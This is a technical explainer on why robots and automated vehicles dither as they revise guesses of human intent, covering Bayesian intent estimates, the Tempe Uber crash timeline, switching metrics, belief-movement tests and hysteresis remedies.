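# Dithering and Hesitation in Agents That Keep Revising Their Guess of Human Intent

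## How an agent guesses what a person intends, and why it may dither

Robots, automated vehicles and software assistants that work around people often act on a guess about what a person wants or is about to do. As the person moves, speaks or types, the agent updates its guess and may change its plan. Dithering is repeated switching between plans that wastes time or reduces safety and isn't justified by new information. A dithering robot swerves or keeps stopping and starting, while a dithering software assistant keeps reversing its own work.

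In the simplest case, a robot and a person approach each other head-on in a corridor with room to pass on either side, and they need to choose different sides. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, staged this meeting more than a thousand times in a laboratory hallway 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long. Their 45 participants walked from end to end, placing stickers on easels, while a wheeled robot drove the other way. One version of the robot's software ran a loop twenty times a second. It measured the person's position and velocity, projected their path forward in a straight line, and computed how likely they were to pass on each side. It then chose the side the person seemed less likely to take, scored 250 candidate trajectories reaching three seconds ahead, and sent a command to the wheels.

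One pass through such a loop (observe, update the guess, choose a plan, act) is a replanning cycle. The robot in the experiment drove at 0.33 metres per second and undistracted people walked at about 1.1, so a robot and a person approaching each other from five metres apart would meet after roughly three and a half seconds, or about seventy cycles. Nothing in the basic loop makes one cycle's choice agree with the previous one.

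Forbidding revision altogether has drawbacks, though. Another version of the robot picked a side at random and kept to it throughout the encounter. Participants rated that robot less competent than the one that adapted (5.05 against 5.66 on a nine-point scale) and felt more discomfort near it, although they walked about as smoothly with both.

### The intent estimate

The robot's probabilities over what the person is trying to do are its intent estimate. Bayes' rule updates them after each observed movement:

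P(g | u) = P(u | g) P(g) / Σ P(u | g′) P(g′)

Here g is one candidate intention, such as passing on the left, and u is the movement. P(g) is the probability of that intention before the movement. The sum runs over every intention on the robot's list, which makes the new probabilities add up to one. The result serves as P(g) in the next cycle. An intention that is missing from the list can never gain probability. If a person is heading for a doorway that the designers left out, the robot will interpret the movement as an odd way of passing on the left or right.

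The rule needs a value for P(u | g), the chance of seeing this movement if g is the true intention. The usual assumption is that people more often take actions that are cheap for their goal. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021), which concerns robots that people steer by remote control, gives the standard formula for whole trajectories. For a single movement it becomes

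P(u | g) = exp(−β C(u, g)) / Σ exp(−β C(u′, g))

where C(u, g) is the cost of the movement to someone with that intention, in distance or time for example, and the sum covers the movements the person could have made instead.

The number β is the rationality parameter. At zero, the modelled person moves at random, so the robot learns nothing from any movement and its intent estimate stays where it began. As β grows, the modelled person takes the lowest-cost action nearly every time, and a few centimetres of drift towards one wall become strong evidence. Designers typically fix β in advance, often at 1. Because β multiplies a cost, its value is hard to interpret without knowing the cost's units. Goyal and colleagues use the same formula but divide the cost by a parameter λ, so a large λ has the same effect as a small β.

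Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, proposed treating β as a measure of how well the robot's model currently fits the person. In one example, a walker bends around a coffee spill that the model does not include. A robot with a high, fixed β keeps predicting the direct route. Their robot, a small quadcopter, instead kept a probability for each of about ten values of β and updated those by Bayes' rule too, so surprising movements widened its predictions within a few steps. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, update intentions and β values jointly and use a graphics processor to produce predictions 125 times a second. They say this lets a planner respond to subtle changes in behaviour, which they count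 as an advantage. It is one for avoiding collisions, but when two plans are nearly equal in merit, it also lets noise quickly affect how the robot moves.

### Five observations, two switches

Suppose the robot considers only two intentions, left and right, and starts with even odds. Each observation favours one side by 0.6 to 0.4, so it multiplies the odds on that side by 1.5. The robot plans for the more likely intention and keeps its current choice if the two are tied.

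| Observation | Side it favours | Belief in "left" | Robot plans for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | 0.6 | left |
| 2 | right | 0.5 | left (tie) |
| 3 | right | 0.4 | right |
| 4 | left | 0.5 | right (tie) |
| 5 | left | 0.6 | left |

The robot has switched twice. The two observations for right cancel two of the three for left, so the robot ends with the same net evidence it had after the first observation. At twenty cycles a second, all five observations take a quarter of a second.

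Retuning β does not help here. Doubling it changes the beliefs to 0.69, 0.5, 0.31, 0.5 and 0.69. The swings are wider, but the robot still switches twice because the rule depends only on which side of one half the belief falls. The starting odds matter more. In the hallway experiment, 69 per cent of encounters resolved to the same side, which is evidence of a local convention. If that side is the left and the robot takes 0.69 as its starting belief, the same five observations give 0.77, 0.69, 0.60, 0.69 and 0.77, and it never switches. However, the robot is then slower to recognise people who ignore the convention.

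Longer encounters allow more needless switches. If a person walks straight down the middle, each observation is in effect a coin toss, and over seventy cycles the same rule produces about three switches on average, none of them informative. Unlike coin tosses, real observations are not independent. A camera that records a person every twentieth of a second captures one sway of the shoulders in several frames, and a robot that multiplies the odds at each frame counts that sway as several pieces of evidence.

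### What dithering is not

People change their minds, and an agent that revises its guess once in response to evidence of this is not dithering. *I've Changed My Mind* (2025) describes a robot that guides a pedestrian to an unknown destination, treats certain departures from the expected route as a change of goal, and adjusts its help. A robot that gives all past observations equal weight is slow to make such a revision. After twenty observations that suggest a person is going left, it needs twenty that suggest right before its belief returns to one half. Fisac and colleagues give older observations less weight when they estimate β. Doing the same for intentions shortens the delay, but it also keeps the belief nearer to one half, where small errors can change which goal the robot favors. Much of the design problem is this tradeoff between speed and stability, and tests for excessive revision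 have to allow for it.

A deliberate pause can look like indecision to an observer. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), the robot searches a tree of alternating robot and human moves for an action that advances its own task and makes the person's next action more informative. It takes that action, deliberately waits for the person's response, and then updates its estimate of their goal.

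Hesitation is a broader word that covers any pause, slowdown or partial withdrawal before or during an action, by a machine or a person, whatever the reason. In *Design of Hesitation Gestures for Nonverbal Human-Robot Negotiation of Conflicts*, Moon, Hashmi and colleagues (2021) deliberately built it into a robot to negotiate who gets a shared resource first, and compared it favourably with plain stopping. In *Dance2Hesitate*, Bangalore Raghu, Soukhovei and colleagues (2026) point out that people may take a pause for caution in one setting and for a malfunction in another. Because hesitation describes motion and dithering describes a series of choices, a robot that swerves at full speed can dither without hesitating.

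The freezing robot problem arises when a robot stops because it predicts that every available path is unsafe. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) traces one cause to overly cautious forecasts, which together cover all the floor the robot could use. Lowering the rationality parameter β can make a robot less jumpy, but it also spreads the prediction of where a person will be. A planner with a strict limit on collision risk (Fisac and colleagues used 1 per cent) may then find no acceptable path through a narrow corridor, leaving the robot stationary. Better forecasts of each individual do not always prevent freezing. The 2018 paper takes up an earlier argument that a robot can freeze even when it knows everyone's path perfectly, if its model leaves out how people and robots make room for each other.

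Papers define freezing differently. The original definition, quoted in *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024), included "unnecessary maneuvers" as well as stopping, and *Frozone* (2020) describes a frozen robot as one that either halts or oscillates indefinitely. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* proposes widening the term to cover robots that are overcautious or overaggressive in thinner crowds. It cites a threefold loss of performance at 0.2 to 0.55 people per square metre, while in other work literal freezing began only at 0.55. The narrow sense is more useful for repairing a robot, because a robot with no acceptable path needs different predictions or a different risk limit, while one that alternates between two acceptable paths needs neither.

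In a standoff, each party waits for the other and neither moves, even though the way may be clear. *Walking with Robots* (2026), a video study of robots in transit spaces, shows how one can begin. A robot stopped among airport passengers, who could not tell whether it was letting them through. They started to walk around it, but the robot set off at almost the same moment, and a mother and child had to hurry to get past. If the passengers had kept waiting for the robot while it waited for them, the result would have been a standoff.

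### When the belief moves and when the decision moves

In the five-observation example, the belief and the decision changed together, but a belief can also change without changing the decision. A robot's belief in "left" may fall from 0.95 to 0.55 without affecting its plan. At long range, the belief may even cross one half harmlessly, because driving straight ahead suits either intention.

An agent can also dither when no person is involved. *The Irrational Machine* (Howard, 2025) describes a robot in a small, unchanging grid, with two routes of equal cost around an obstacle. The robot replans at every tick, and a rounding error or the order of entries in a queue decides which route comes out ahead, so its first step alternates between right and up. Howard calls this action flip-flop. He distinguishes it from plan churn, in which the robot keeps rewriting the first few steps of its path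 because estimated costs vary by a per cent or so, and from paralysis, in which it keeps planning and takes no step. If the planner is the cause, a better model of human intent would not fix any of these problems.

Biologists described this problem earlier. In *The basal ganglia*, Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999) use "dithering" for a selector that oscillates between two closely matched competitors. They also describe a mechanism that the grid lacks, in which acting on a choice weakens the reason for it. An animal that starts to eat becomes less hungry, so thirst overtakes hunger and it goes to drink. Drinking then reduces its thirst until hunger is stronger again. As a remedy, they propose persistence in the switching mechanism, or hysteresis, so that leaving the current choice takes more evidence than keeping it.

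Dithering near people has three main sources. First, faults in perception and memory, such as a tracker that flickers between two positions or a filter that discards evidence too soon, make the intent estimate unstable. Second, if the decision rule has no commitment, meaning no stated condition for reconsidering a plan, any small change in the estimate or in the planner's arithmetic can change the agent's course. Third, when a person is adapting to the agent, the agent's last move affects what it observes next, so a person stepping aside for a robot looks like someone with a new intention.

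Many prediction models assume that the person does not react to the robot. Fisac and colleagues make this assumption, which they consider reasonable for a small drone that keeps out of people's way. It is a poor assumption when a person and a robot meet in a narrow corridor or carry a table together. Matsumoto and Riek discuss the table example in *Fluent Coordination in Proximate Human Robot Teaming*. Once the robot detects that its partner has adjusted to its speed, it might hold that speed for the rest of the carry to avoid confusing the partner, and keep adapting only the shape of its path.

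## Finding the cause in the log

A flickering tracker, a swinging intent estimate and a planner that breaks ties at random can all make a robot swerve in much the same way. To tell these causes apart, an engineer can align five layers of the log to a common clock: raw detections, object labels, intent estimate, chosen plan and executed motion. The engineer then checks the layers in that order, and the problem begins in the first one that switches back and forth.

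| Layer | What to record in each replanning cycle | Likely fault if this layer alternates first |
|---|---|---|
| Raw detections | Position, sensor, time of measurement | A flickering tracker, or a person who really is stepping to and fro |
| Object label | Label, its score, identity and age of the track | Two labels with nearly equal scores |
| Intent estimate | Probability of each intention, before and after the observation | Rationality parameter too high, evidence lost too soon, or one movement counted several times |
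| Chosen plan | Type of plan, its score, the runner-up's score | No commitment, or near-ties that rounding decides |
| Executed motion | Commanded and measured speed and heading | A controller that overshoots |

Each log entry needs the time of the original measurement as well as the time the data arrived. A camera image can take a fifth of a second to reach the planner, which is four cycles for a robot that replans twenty times a second. If the log records only arrival times, an effect can appear in it before its cause.

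The first layer to alternate may be the cause, which the engineer can check by replaying the recorded data with that layer's output held constant. If the plan stops alternating, that layer is the source, and if it continues, there is a second fault further down. When the raw detections alternate, video will usually show whether the person was really moving that way. If so, the person may have been reacting to the robot, in which case the cause is the feedback loop between them.

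### The Tempe crash, layer by layer

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published a timeline from the vehicle's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). A human operator was in the driver's seat, but the software was driving, at about 44 miles per hour (71 km/h), when it first detected the woman.

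| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Plan or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (radar) | none | continues in lane |
| 5.2 | other (lidar, as are all later labels) | static | continues |
| 4.2 | vehicle | static | continues |
| 3.9 | vehicle | left through lane | continues |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and other, alternating several times | static and left through lane, alternating | continues |
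| 2.6 | bicycle | static | continues |
| 2.5 | bicycle | left through lane | continues |
| 1.5 | other | static, partly in the SUV's lane | plans to steer around her on the right |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the SUV's lane | steering plan no longer possible; suppression of braking begins |
| 0.2 | bicycle | in the SUV's lane | suppression ends; alert sounds; plans a gradual slowdown |

The system reported no sensor failure and tracked the woman until the crash. The label was the first layer to alternate, and the predicted path alternated with it.

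The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains how the label changes affected the predictions. The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal assigned according to its label. It usually assumed that a vehicle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as standing still. Whenever the woman's label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Without that history, it predicted "static". If the label stayed the same at the next update, the software had a short history again and predicted that she would travel along the left through lane, next to the SUV. The next label change returned the prediction to "static".

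Neither prediction put her in the SUV's path, though she was walking towards its lane the whole time. The software did not place her partly in that lane until 1.5 seconds before impact, about four seconds after it first detected her. Her positions over those seconds formed a line across the road, but the software discarded the earlier positions each time it changed her label.

Steadier labels alone would probably not have been enough. When the label held briefly at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the software still predicted that she would travel along the lane. Its designers had not included her goal, crossing away from a crosswalk, among those it could assign to a pedestrian. It could have extrapolated her path from her observed speed, but only while it kept labelling her as a pedestrian, and it never labelled her as one.

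The two lowest layers hardly changed. Between 5.6 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the SUV's speed stayed between 44.3 and 44.8 miles per hour. The vehicle did not dither by the definition used here, because its plan did not switch back and forth. An engineer who checked only for swerving or uneven speed would have found nothing wrong. The SUV began to slow about 1.5 seconds before impact, just as the label changed from "bicycle" to "other", but the timing was a coincidence. The software had planned 3.6 seconds before impact to slow for an upcoming right turn.

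Uber told investigators that it suppressed braking for one second because it feared false alarms, which could make the car carry out extreme manoeuvres for no reason. It called this action suppression and applied it in emergencies, which it defined as situations that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. During that second, the software held back the brakes while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or while the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when the second began.

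In Tempe the hazard was real, and the SUV travelled about 19 metres during that second. Even then the software did not brake hard. Its designers allowed full automatic braking only if it would prevent the collision, and by then it could not. Braking could also build up no faster than 5 m/s³. At that rate the brakes need 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds were left when the suppression began.

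Uber changed the software before it resumed road tests in December 2018. The new version kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed. It could also assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing mid-block, and it no longer suppressed braking in an emergency. Uber reran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version, which recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. The rerun included all of these changes and others, so it can't show how much keeping the earlier positions contributed. Uber reported no rise in false alarms after it removed the suppression, but it was then testing at no more than 25 miles per hour, compared with 45 before the crash.

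The NTSB also found causes outside the software. It named the operator's failure to watch the road, because she was distracted by her phone, as the probable cause. She had been looking down for about five of the last six seconds, and the investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The contributing factors they listed included Uber's weak risk assessment, its poor oversight of its operators, Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement.

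### Measures of switching, and what each one misses

An engineer can use a single log to find where an alternation starts, but needs measures that apply to many encounters to find out how often it happens or whether a repair has worked. For a robot in a corridor, an encounter might start when a person comes within five metres and end when the two have passed each other.

The simplest measure is the number of plan switches per encounter, where a switch is a cycle whose plan type differs from the previous cycle's. This measure requires a list of plan types, such as pass left, pass right and stop, and it misses any wavering within a type. It also counts justified and needless revisions alike. Counting returns to an abandoned plan separately helps tell them apart, because a robot that follows a person's single change of mind switches once and does not return. The five-observation example in the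 previous section has two switches and one return. Long encounters leave room for more switches, so the duration should be reported with the count.

A course reversal is a switch between moving left and moving right. The engineer has to set a minimum sideways speed, or the robot's ordinary wobble will count. Counting reversals reflects what people nearby can see, but it misses stop-and-go motion, which needs a similar count of switches between speeding up and slowing down. It also misses brief flips in the plan. The hallway robot in Goyal and colleagues' experiment moved less than two centimetres per cycle, so a plan that flipped for one cycle would have left almost no trace in its path.

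Path irregularity is the amount of unnecessary turning in a path, in radians per metre travelled. Goyal and colleagues measured it for the people in their hallway and found no significant differences among five versions of the robot's software, but the people's average acceleration did differ. In a corridor two metres wide, people may adjust their speed more than their direction, and path irregularity measures only turning.

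Two measures from research on automated driving compare successive plans directly. Song, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Shake the Wheel*, define trajectory prediction consistency (TPC) as the distance between the path a vehicle plans now and the path it planned one step earlier, measured in the same coordinates over the period the two plans share. TPC is in metres, and despite its name, a lower figure means more consistent plans. It describes a whole dataset, so it can't identify individual bad encounters. Easy driving can also lower the figure and hide inconsistency in harder scenes. Most scenes in the recordings they used involve straight roads, so Song and colleagues assembled a separate set of 17 scenes with turns as a harder test.

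The driving benchmark NAVSIM v2 includes a pass-or-fail continuity test called Extended Comfort. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Code WAM*, give its definition. The evaluator simulates the vehicle following two successive plans, aligns them in time, and computes the root-mean-square difference between them for four quantities:

| Quantity | Largest difference allowed |
|---|---|
| Acceleration (magnitude) | 0.7 m/s² |
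| Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes (magnitude) | 0.5 m/s³ |
| Yaw rate, the speed at which the vehicle turns | 0.1 rad/s |
| Yaw acceleration | 0.1 rad/s² |

The pair of plans fails if any one difference is too large. Comparing the plans catches a fault that checking each one alone misses. World4Drive, one of the planners in Chen and colleagues' comparison, scores 98.0 per cent on whether each plan continues smoothly from the vehicle's past motion, but only 53.9 per cent on Extended Comfort, because its new plans often depart from the ones before them.

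A better overall driving score doesn't guarantee better continuity either. Chen and colleagues had a learned scoring model choose from sets of candidate plans. As the set grew from 1 to 64 plans, the overall score rose from 40.0 to 54.6, but the share of successive plans that passed a version of the continuity test fell from 45.2 to 40.2 per cent. They also show seven scenes in which 20 to 30 of the 34 candidates would have continued the previous plan acceptably. The plan the model scored highest failed in all seven. These are selected examples, but they show how an engineer can narrow down a fault. If good continuations were available and the planner didn't choose them, the problem is in how it chooses.

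Chen and colleagues note that a plan can pass the test and still be unsafe. The test also checks planned motion rather than what a vehicle actually did. It can miss dithering because none of the four quantities is a position. Suppose one plan curves left at 0.04 radians per second and the next curves right at the same rate. Their yaw rates differ by 0.08, which is within the limit. But at 10 metres per second, the two plans would put the vehicle in positions about a metre and a half apart after two seconds, possibly on opposite sides of a cyclist.

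The interval between the plans matters too. Chen and colleagues' examples compare plans half a second apart. A planner that ran at twenty cycles a second and alternated between left and right on every cycle would return to the same plan after ten cycles, so plans logged every half second would all match.

Conflict-resolution time describes the encounter as a whole. Goyal and colleagues start with the closest distance that the person and the robot would reach if both kept their current velocities. With Δp as their relative position and Δv as their relative velocity, the time until that closest point is

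τ = max(0, −Δp·Δv / |Δv|²)

and the predicted distance is |Δp + τΔv|. Two parties walking towards each other on parallel lines 0.3 metres apart have a predicted distance of 0.3 metres, and the conflict is unresolved. It counts as resolved from the moment when the predicted distance rises above 0.8 metres and stays there until they pass. The measure is the time from that moment to the closest approach, so a larger value means an earlier resolution. Averages for the five versions of the robot ranged from 0.08 to 1.63 seconds, a clear difference where path irregularity had shown none.

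The figure does not depend on what happened before the resolution. A robot that changes sides four times and then settles 1.6 seconds before passing gets the same value as one that chooses its side at once and reaches a clear distance at the same moment. A low value does not show who was responsible, so Goyal and colleagues also estimated the robot's share of the avoidance by comparing each change in its velocity with what would have happened if it had kept going as before.

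An agent that sticks to its plan whatever people do can score well on every one of these measures. The hallway robot that picked a side at random and kept to it resolved conflicts about as early as the version that adapted (1.22 seconds against 1.16, not significantly different), although participants thought it less competent. A robot that never changed its plan would have no plan switches. Any report on dithering should therefore also give collisions, closest distances and the delay between a person's real change of course and the agent's response.

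### Testing whether beliefs move too much

None of the measures so far applies to the intent estimate. The estimate should change somewhat, because one that never changed would be useless. Engineers need a standard for how much change the evidence can justify.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, compare how much a belief moves with how much uncertainty falls. Let p be the probability the robot assigns to a person intending to pass on the left, and assume for now that the intention is fixed. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in p. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is one half and zero when the robot is certain. If the robot updates by Bayes' rule with a correct model of people, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Such a robot can change its mind a good deal, but on average it must become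 more certain as it does.

The proof takes one line of algebra. If the belief goes from p to p′, then

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′)

The left side is the movement in that step minus the fall in uncertainty. For a correct Bayesian, the average of p′ over everything that might happen next is p, because a robot that expected its belief to rise should have raised it already. The right side therefore averages zero, at every step and over the whole encounter. Beliefs that move too much tend to fall back towards one half, which makes the average positive.

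Uncertainty can't fall below zero, so the total expected movement can't exceed the uncertainty at the start. From an even prior, this limit is 0.25. Ten moves between 0.4 and 0.6 add 0.04 each, for a total of 0.40. If a robot's total movement averages 0.40 across encounters, its beliefs are moving more than they would under any correct model. The test requires only the robot's logged probabilities, so it can be run without a record of what people intended.

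However, a total of 0.40 in a single encounter is weak evidence of faulty updating, because the equality holds on average and a correct robot will sometimes meet a person whose early movements are misleading. Augenblick and Rabin prove that from an even prior, a correct Bayesian whose belief ends in certainty has at most a 5 per cent chance of movement above about 2.07. Based on numerical work, they believe the true cutoff is nearer 1.31. A belief alternating between 0.4 and 0.6 would need 33 moves to exceed 1.31. No single encounter can show that a belief moved too little.

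Selection makes single encounters even less reliable. Engineers often open a log because the robot wobbled, and an encounter picked for its wobble will show a lot of movement whether or not the model is at fault. A sound test subtracts the fall in uncertainty from the movement in each encounter, averages the results over a large, unselected set, and checks whether that average differs from zero by more than chance would allow. Augenblick and Rabin advise using this kind of test only if the total movement in the data is at least 3, which takes at least a dozen encounters when each starts from an even prior.

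The size of the excess is also informative. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events and found that the forecasts moved about 20 per cent more than uncertainty fell. An algorithm that estimates baseball teams' chances of winning during play produced estimates that moved slightly less than uncertainty fell, so software can fail the test in either direction.

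With a correct model for comparison, the two halves of the test help identify the fault. In Augenblick and Rabin's simple model of updating, if an agent gives too little weight to its earlier belief, its belief moves too much and it ends up less certain than it should be. In a robot, a filter that forgets too quickly would have this effect. If the agent gives too much weight to each new signal, its belief also moves too much, but it ends up too certain, as it would with a rationality parameter set too high.

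Averages can hide errors that cancel out. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. If an agent did the same, its total might look about right, so the test is worth running separately on small drifts and on decisive steps.

#### How often to sample the belief

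For a correct Bayesian, the equality holds at any sampling interval, so using every cycle should give the same result as using every tenth cycle. With a faulty model, the two results may be very different. For example, the robot from the previous section records one sway of a person's shoulders in several frames and treats each frame as new evidence. In this example, each sway lasts four frames and points to the true side 60 per cent of the time, and the robot starts from an even prior and sees two sways.

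| How the engineer samples the belief | Expected movement | Expected fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| After every frame | 0.045 | 0.111 |
| After every sway | 0.175 | 0.111 |

The belief seems to move too little when measured frame by frame, because it climbs in small steps and squaring makes small steps count for less. Measured over each sway, it moves more than 1.5 times as much as it should. An engineer who looked only at the frame-by-frame figure would conclude that the robot was too sluggish and might make it even jumpier. A large gap between the two figures is a sign that the robot is counting the same evidence more than once.

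#### When the beliefs are themselves estimates

A robot can log its probabilities exactly, but the beliefs of a person or a language model usually have to be estimated. Errors in the estimates look like extra movement. If each reading has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the errors add 0.005 to the expected movement at every step. Over seventy steps they add 0.35, which is more than the whole allowance from an even prior.

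Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, encountered this problem when they studied how five language models choose laboratory experiments. They used another language model to estimate each model's beliefs from its reasoning. They point out that noise in these estimates, if not corrected for, makes even a perfectly rational agent appear to overreact. After correcting for it, they still found that the models overreacted to new data.

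The correction should cover only errors made in reading the belief. If a noisy tracker makes the robot's belief itself fluctuate, the extra movement is real and is what the engineer is looking for.

#### Counting full swings

Doob's upcrossing inequality, a standard result in probability theory, supplies another test. It ignores small flutters and counts large swings. Choose a low level a and a high level b. An upcrossing is a rise in the belief from a or below to b or above, however many steps it takes. For a correct Bayesian with a fixed hidden intention, the expected number of upcrossings in an encounter of any length is at most

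a / (b − a)

For levels of 0.3 and 0.7, the limit is 0.75.

A betting argument shows why. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if the person intends to pass on the left and nothing otherwise, and its price always equals the robot's belief. A bettor buys one ticket when the price is 0.3 or less, sells it once the price reaches 0.7, and repeats. Each completed trade earns at least 0.4. If the robot's beliefs are correct, no trading scheme can make money on average, so losses must balance these gains. The bettor can lose only on a ticket still held at the end, and can lose at most the 0.3 paid for it. The average number of completed trades therefore can't exceed 0.3/0.4, or 0.75.

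The limit is tighter still, at 0.375, when the prior is even. The person intends to go left half the time, and still having the ticket is not a loss in those cases.

This limit also applies to an average. From an even prior, a correct robot has at most about a 1 per cent chance of three upcrossings between 0.3 and 0.7 in one encounter. That would be striking in a single log, but a fleet with ten thousand encounters a week could produce up to about a hundred such encounters without any fault in its model. An average of one upcrossing per encounter, over thousands of encounters, would be much stronger evidence of a fault.

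A robot can pass both tests and still dither. If its belief moves ten times between 0.49 and 0.51, the total movement is only 0.004 and there are no upcrossings, but a planner that follows the more likely side will switch ten times. The engineer should then examine the decision rule rather than the intent estimate.

#### When people really do change their minds

Both tests assume that the hidden intention stays the same. Suppose a person has a 1 per cent chance of changing sides in each cycle. A robot that is 90 per cent sure of "left" should lower its belief to 89.2 per cent before it has seen anything new. Its expected next belief no longer equals its present one, so the proof fails. Over a long encounter, a correct robot would keep revising its belief as the person kept changing sides. The total movement of its belief could grow without limit, and the unmodified tests would wrongly classify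 the robot as faulty.

One remedy is for the robot to predict instead on which side it and the person will finally pass each other. This is a single outcome, even if the person wavers on the way. A correct belief about it satisfies both tests, provided the robot's model allows for changes of mind and for the effect of the robot's own movements on the person.

If the robot has to track the person's current intention, the engineer can apply the movement test to part of each cycle. The robot first adjusts its belief for the chance that the person has changed sides, then updates on the new observation. Only the observation step should count towards movement and the fall in uncertainty, which are still equal on average if the model is correct. The log should therefore hold the belief both before and after each observation.

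Simulating the agent's own model takes more work but covers more, including plan switches, for which neither theorem gives a limit. The engineer uses the model to generate thousands of simulated people, including their changes of mind, and feeds their movements to the same software that runs on the robot. This gives the range of belief movement, upcrossings and plan switches that would be normal if the model were right, and the engineer can then compare real encounters with that range.

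The standard is reliable only if its model of people is accurate. If the designers assume that people change sides every second, the simulated robot will swing constantly, and a jumpy real robot will look normal by comparison. The designers should base the assumed rate on recordings of people in the place where the robot will work.

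## Reducing needless switching with memory, margins and holding times

Five remedies can reduce needless switching, and an engineer would normally try them in the order shown in the table below. Lost history is a fault worth fixing in any case, while the later remedies all make the agent somewhat slower to respond.

| Remedy | Rule | Parameter | What it cures | What it can cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
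| Keeping history | Keep a person's earlier positions and the previous plan when a label or route changes | Length of the memory | Estimates and plans that restart from nothing | Choices based on out-of-date information |
| Smoothing | Average each new belief with earlier ones | Weight on the new belief | Brief outliers | A delay in every response |
| Margin (hysteresis) | Switch only if the other plan is better by a set amount | Size of the margin | Switching between nearly equal plans | A slow response to a real change of mind |
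| Holding time | After a switch, allow no other for a set period | Length of the period | Rapid reversals, whatever their cause | A wrong switch that stays in force |
| Departure cost | Penalise each plan for its distance from the previous one | Weight of the penalty | Small, constant changes to the path | A late response to hazards |

### Keeping history and smoothing the estimate

In Tempe, the software lost the pedestrian's earlier positions each time it changed her label. Planners can lose history in a similar way. teb_local_planner, an open-source planner for ROS (the Robot Operating System, widely used robot software), takes a route from a separate global planner and works out the robot's path and speed over the next stretch. According to ROS's *Changelog for package teb_local_planner* (2020), early versions reset completely whenever the global planner updated the route, even if the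 route had not changed. When updates came every half second to two seconds, the robot moved slightly jerkily. A December 2015 release fixed this by starting from the existing plan and reinitialising only when necessary.

Keeping history does not slow the robot's reactions as long as the history is correct. It can be wrong, for example when two people cross paths and the tracker assigns one person's history to the other. A memory that is too long also makes the robot slow to recognise that a person has changed their mind.

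If the history is intact and the belief still jumps about, the engineer can smooth it:

s = (1 − α) s′ + α p

Here p is the new belief, s′ is the previous smoothed value and s is the new smoothed value. The parameter α lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller α smooths more.

Smoothing prevents needless switching when the belief favours one side on average but dips briefly below one half. If the belief alternates between 0.75 and 0.45, an α of 0.2 keeps the smoothed value between about 0.58 and 0.62, so the robot does not switch. Smoothing does not help with the five corridor observations, where the belief in "left" went 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6. Starting from one half, the smoothed belief is below one half after the third observation and above it after the fifth for any α, so the robot still switches twice, even though the swings are smaller.

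Smoothing also delays the response to real changes. If the belief drops from 0.8 to 0.2 and stays there, the smoothed value with α = 0.2 takes four observations to fall below one half, while the raw belief takes one. Bayes' rule already combines past observations, so smoothing its output adds a second delay. If the noise comes from the tracker, filtering the measured positions is usually better.

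### Requiring a margin before a switch

Hysteresis changes the decision rule without changing the belief. Suppose the robot switches only when its belief in the other side reaches 0.7. Starting from even odds, that belief is 0.69 after two more observations for the other side than for the current one, and 0.77 after three, so the robot needs a margin of three to switch. In the five-observation example, the belief in "right" never rises above 0.6, so the robot plans for left throughout.

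A margin delays the robot's response when a person really does change sides. If the robot has a net three observations for left and needs a net three for right before it switches, it must receive six contrary observations. Suppose one arrives every 0.1 seconds and the robot and the person each move towards the other at 1.2 metres per second. The gap between them shrinks by 1.44 metres while those six observations arrive. Without the margin, the robot would still need four contrary observations to put right ahead, and the gap would shrink by 0.96 metres in that time, so the margin accounts for only a third of the 1.44 metres.

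The next table repeats the calculation for other thresholds. Its last column gives the average number of switches over seventy uninformative observations, such as those of a person walking straight down the middle of the corridor.

| Belief in the other side needed to switch | Contrary observations after a net three | Distance closed | Average needless switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.5 (no margin) | 4 | 0.96 m | 2.8 |
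| 0.65 | 5 | 1.20 m | 1.4 |
| 0.7 | 6 | 1.44 m | 0.9 |
| 0.8 | 7 | 1.68 m | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 2.16 m | 0.4 |

Raising the margin from zero to 0.7 removes about two switches, with a penalty of 0.48 metres. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 removes only another half a switch and adds 0.72 metres to the penalty. The best margin depends on how harmful it would be to choose the wrong side or to switch late.

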